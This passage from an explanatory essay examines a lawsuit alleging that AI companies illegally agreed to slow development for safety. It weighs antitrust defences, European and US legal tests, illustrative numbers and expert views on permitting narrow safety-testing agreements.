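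The case relies mainly on the companies' public statements, as Stan explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety talks between companies, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for one (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). The customers also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July.

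The companies could answer that several people do not form a contract by saying they agree with an essay. They could also say that they were asking the government to act, which US law generally protects even when competitors do it together. The customers do not object to such requests, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer also fears that AI could escape human control, but argues that private deals between profit-seeking companies would make this more likely.

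Both sides can cite the essay's claim that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", as Amodei put it. To the customers, this describes a cartel, but it also describes the shared safety standard discussed earlier, where neither company would pay for tests alone and both gained if they tested together.

Companies can be willing to sign an agreement whether or not it is beneficial overall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown saves the companies 4 in total and subscribers lose 10 from delayed improvements. If the slowdown also spares the whole population an expected loss of 30, its net benefit is 24. If the safety benefit is only 2, the slowdown does a net harm of 4. The companies gain 4 and will sign in either case, so outsiders need evidence about the safety benefit from somebody else.

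Competition law is poorly suited to weighing that benefit. Under the European test, consumers must recover what they lose. Suppose the benefit of 30 is spread evenly across the population. If subscribers are a tenth of the population, they lose 10 and get back only 3, so the agreement fails. If they are half the population, they get back 15 and it could pass, although the total benefit is the same. US courts may be stricter. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by an engineers' association that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court held that the association could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

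That suspicion is reasonable, because companies can use safety standards to shut out rivals. In the 1980s, US makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their supporters to keep a rival plastic product out of the association's safety code.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published the views of a group of competition experts on such agreements in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption from the law but thought official guidance would help, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. One doubted that the agencies had the authority or expertise to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. Another thought it better to regulate AI directly. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who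 chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption.

The case for protecting outsiders through direct regulation is stronger than the case for relying on agreements between companies. Legislators can consider people who don't subscribe to any AI service, they can bind companies that never joined an agreement, and voters can remove them. But regulation is slow, which matters a great deal if the danger is close. In the meantime, a narrow permission for companies to agree on safety tests, with published terms, outside checks and an expiry date, would be easier to defend than a general permission to slow down. No company will pay for the tests alone, and the narrow permission would let companies solve that problem while still competing on price and everything else.

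As of October 3, the companies had received the complaint but had not responded. Levine gives October 14 and 15 as their deadlines. No judge had ruled on whether the alleged agreement existed or was illegal, or on whether the four customers could sue on behalf of all subscribers. The first case conference was set for December 23. People who don't pay for AI have no representative in the case, although they may have the most to gain from a slowdown if it makes AI safer.
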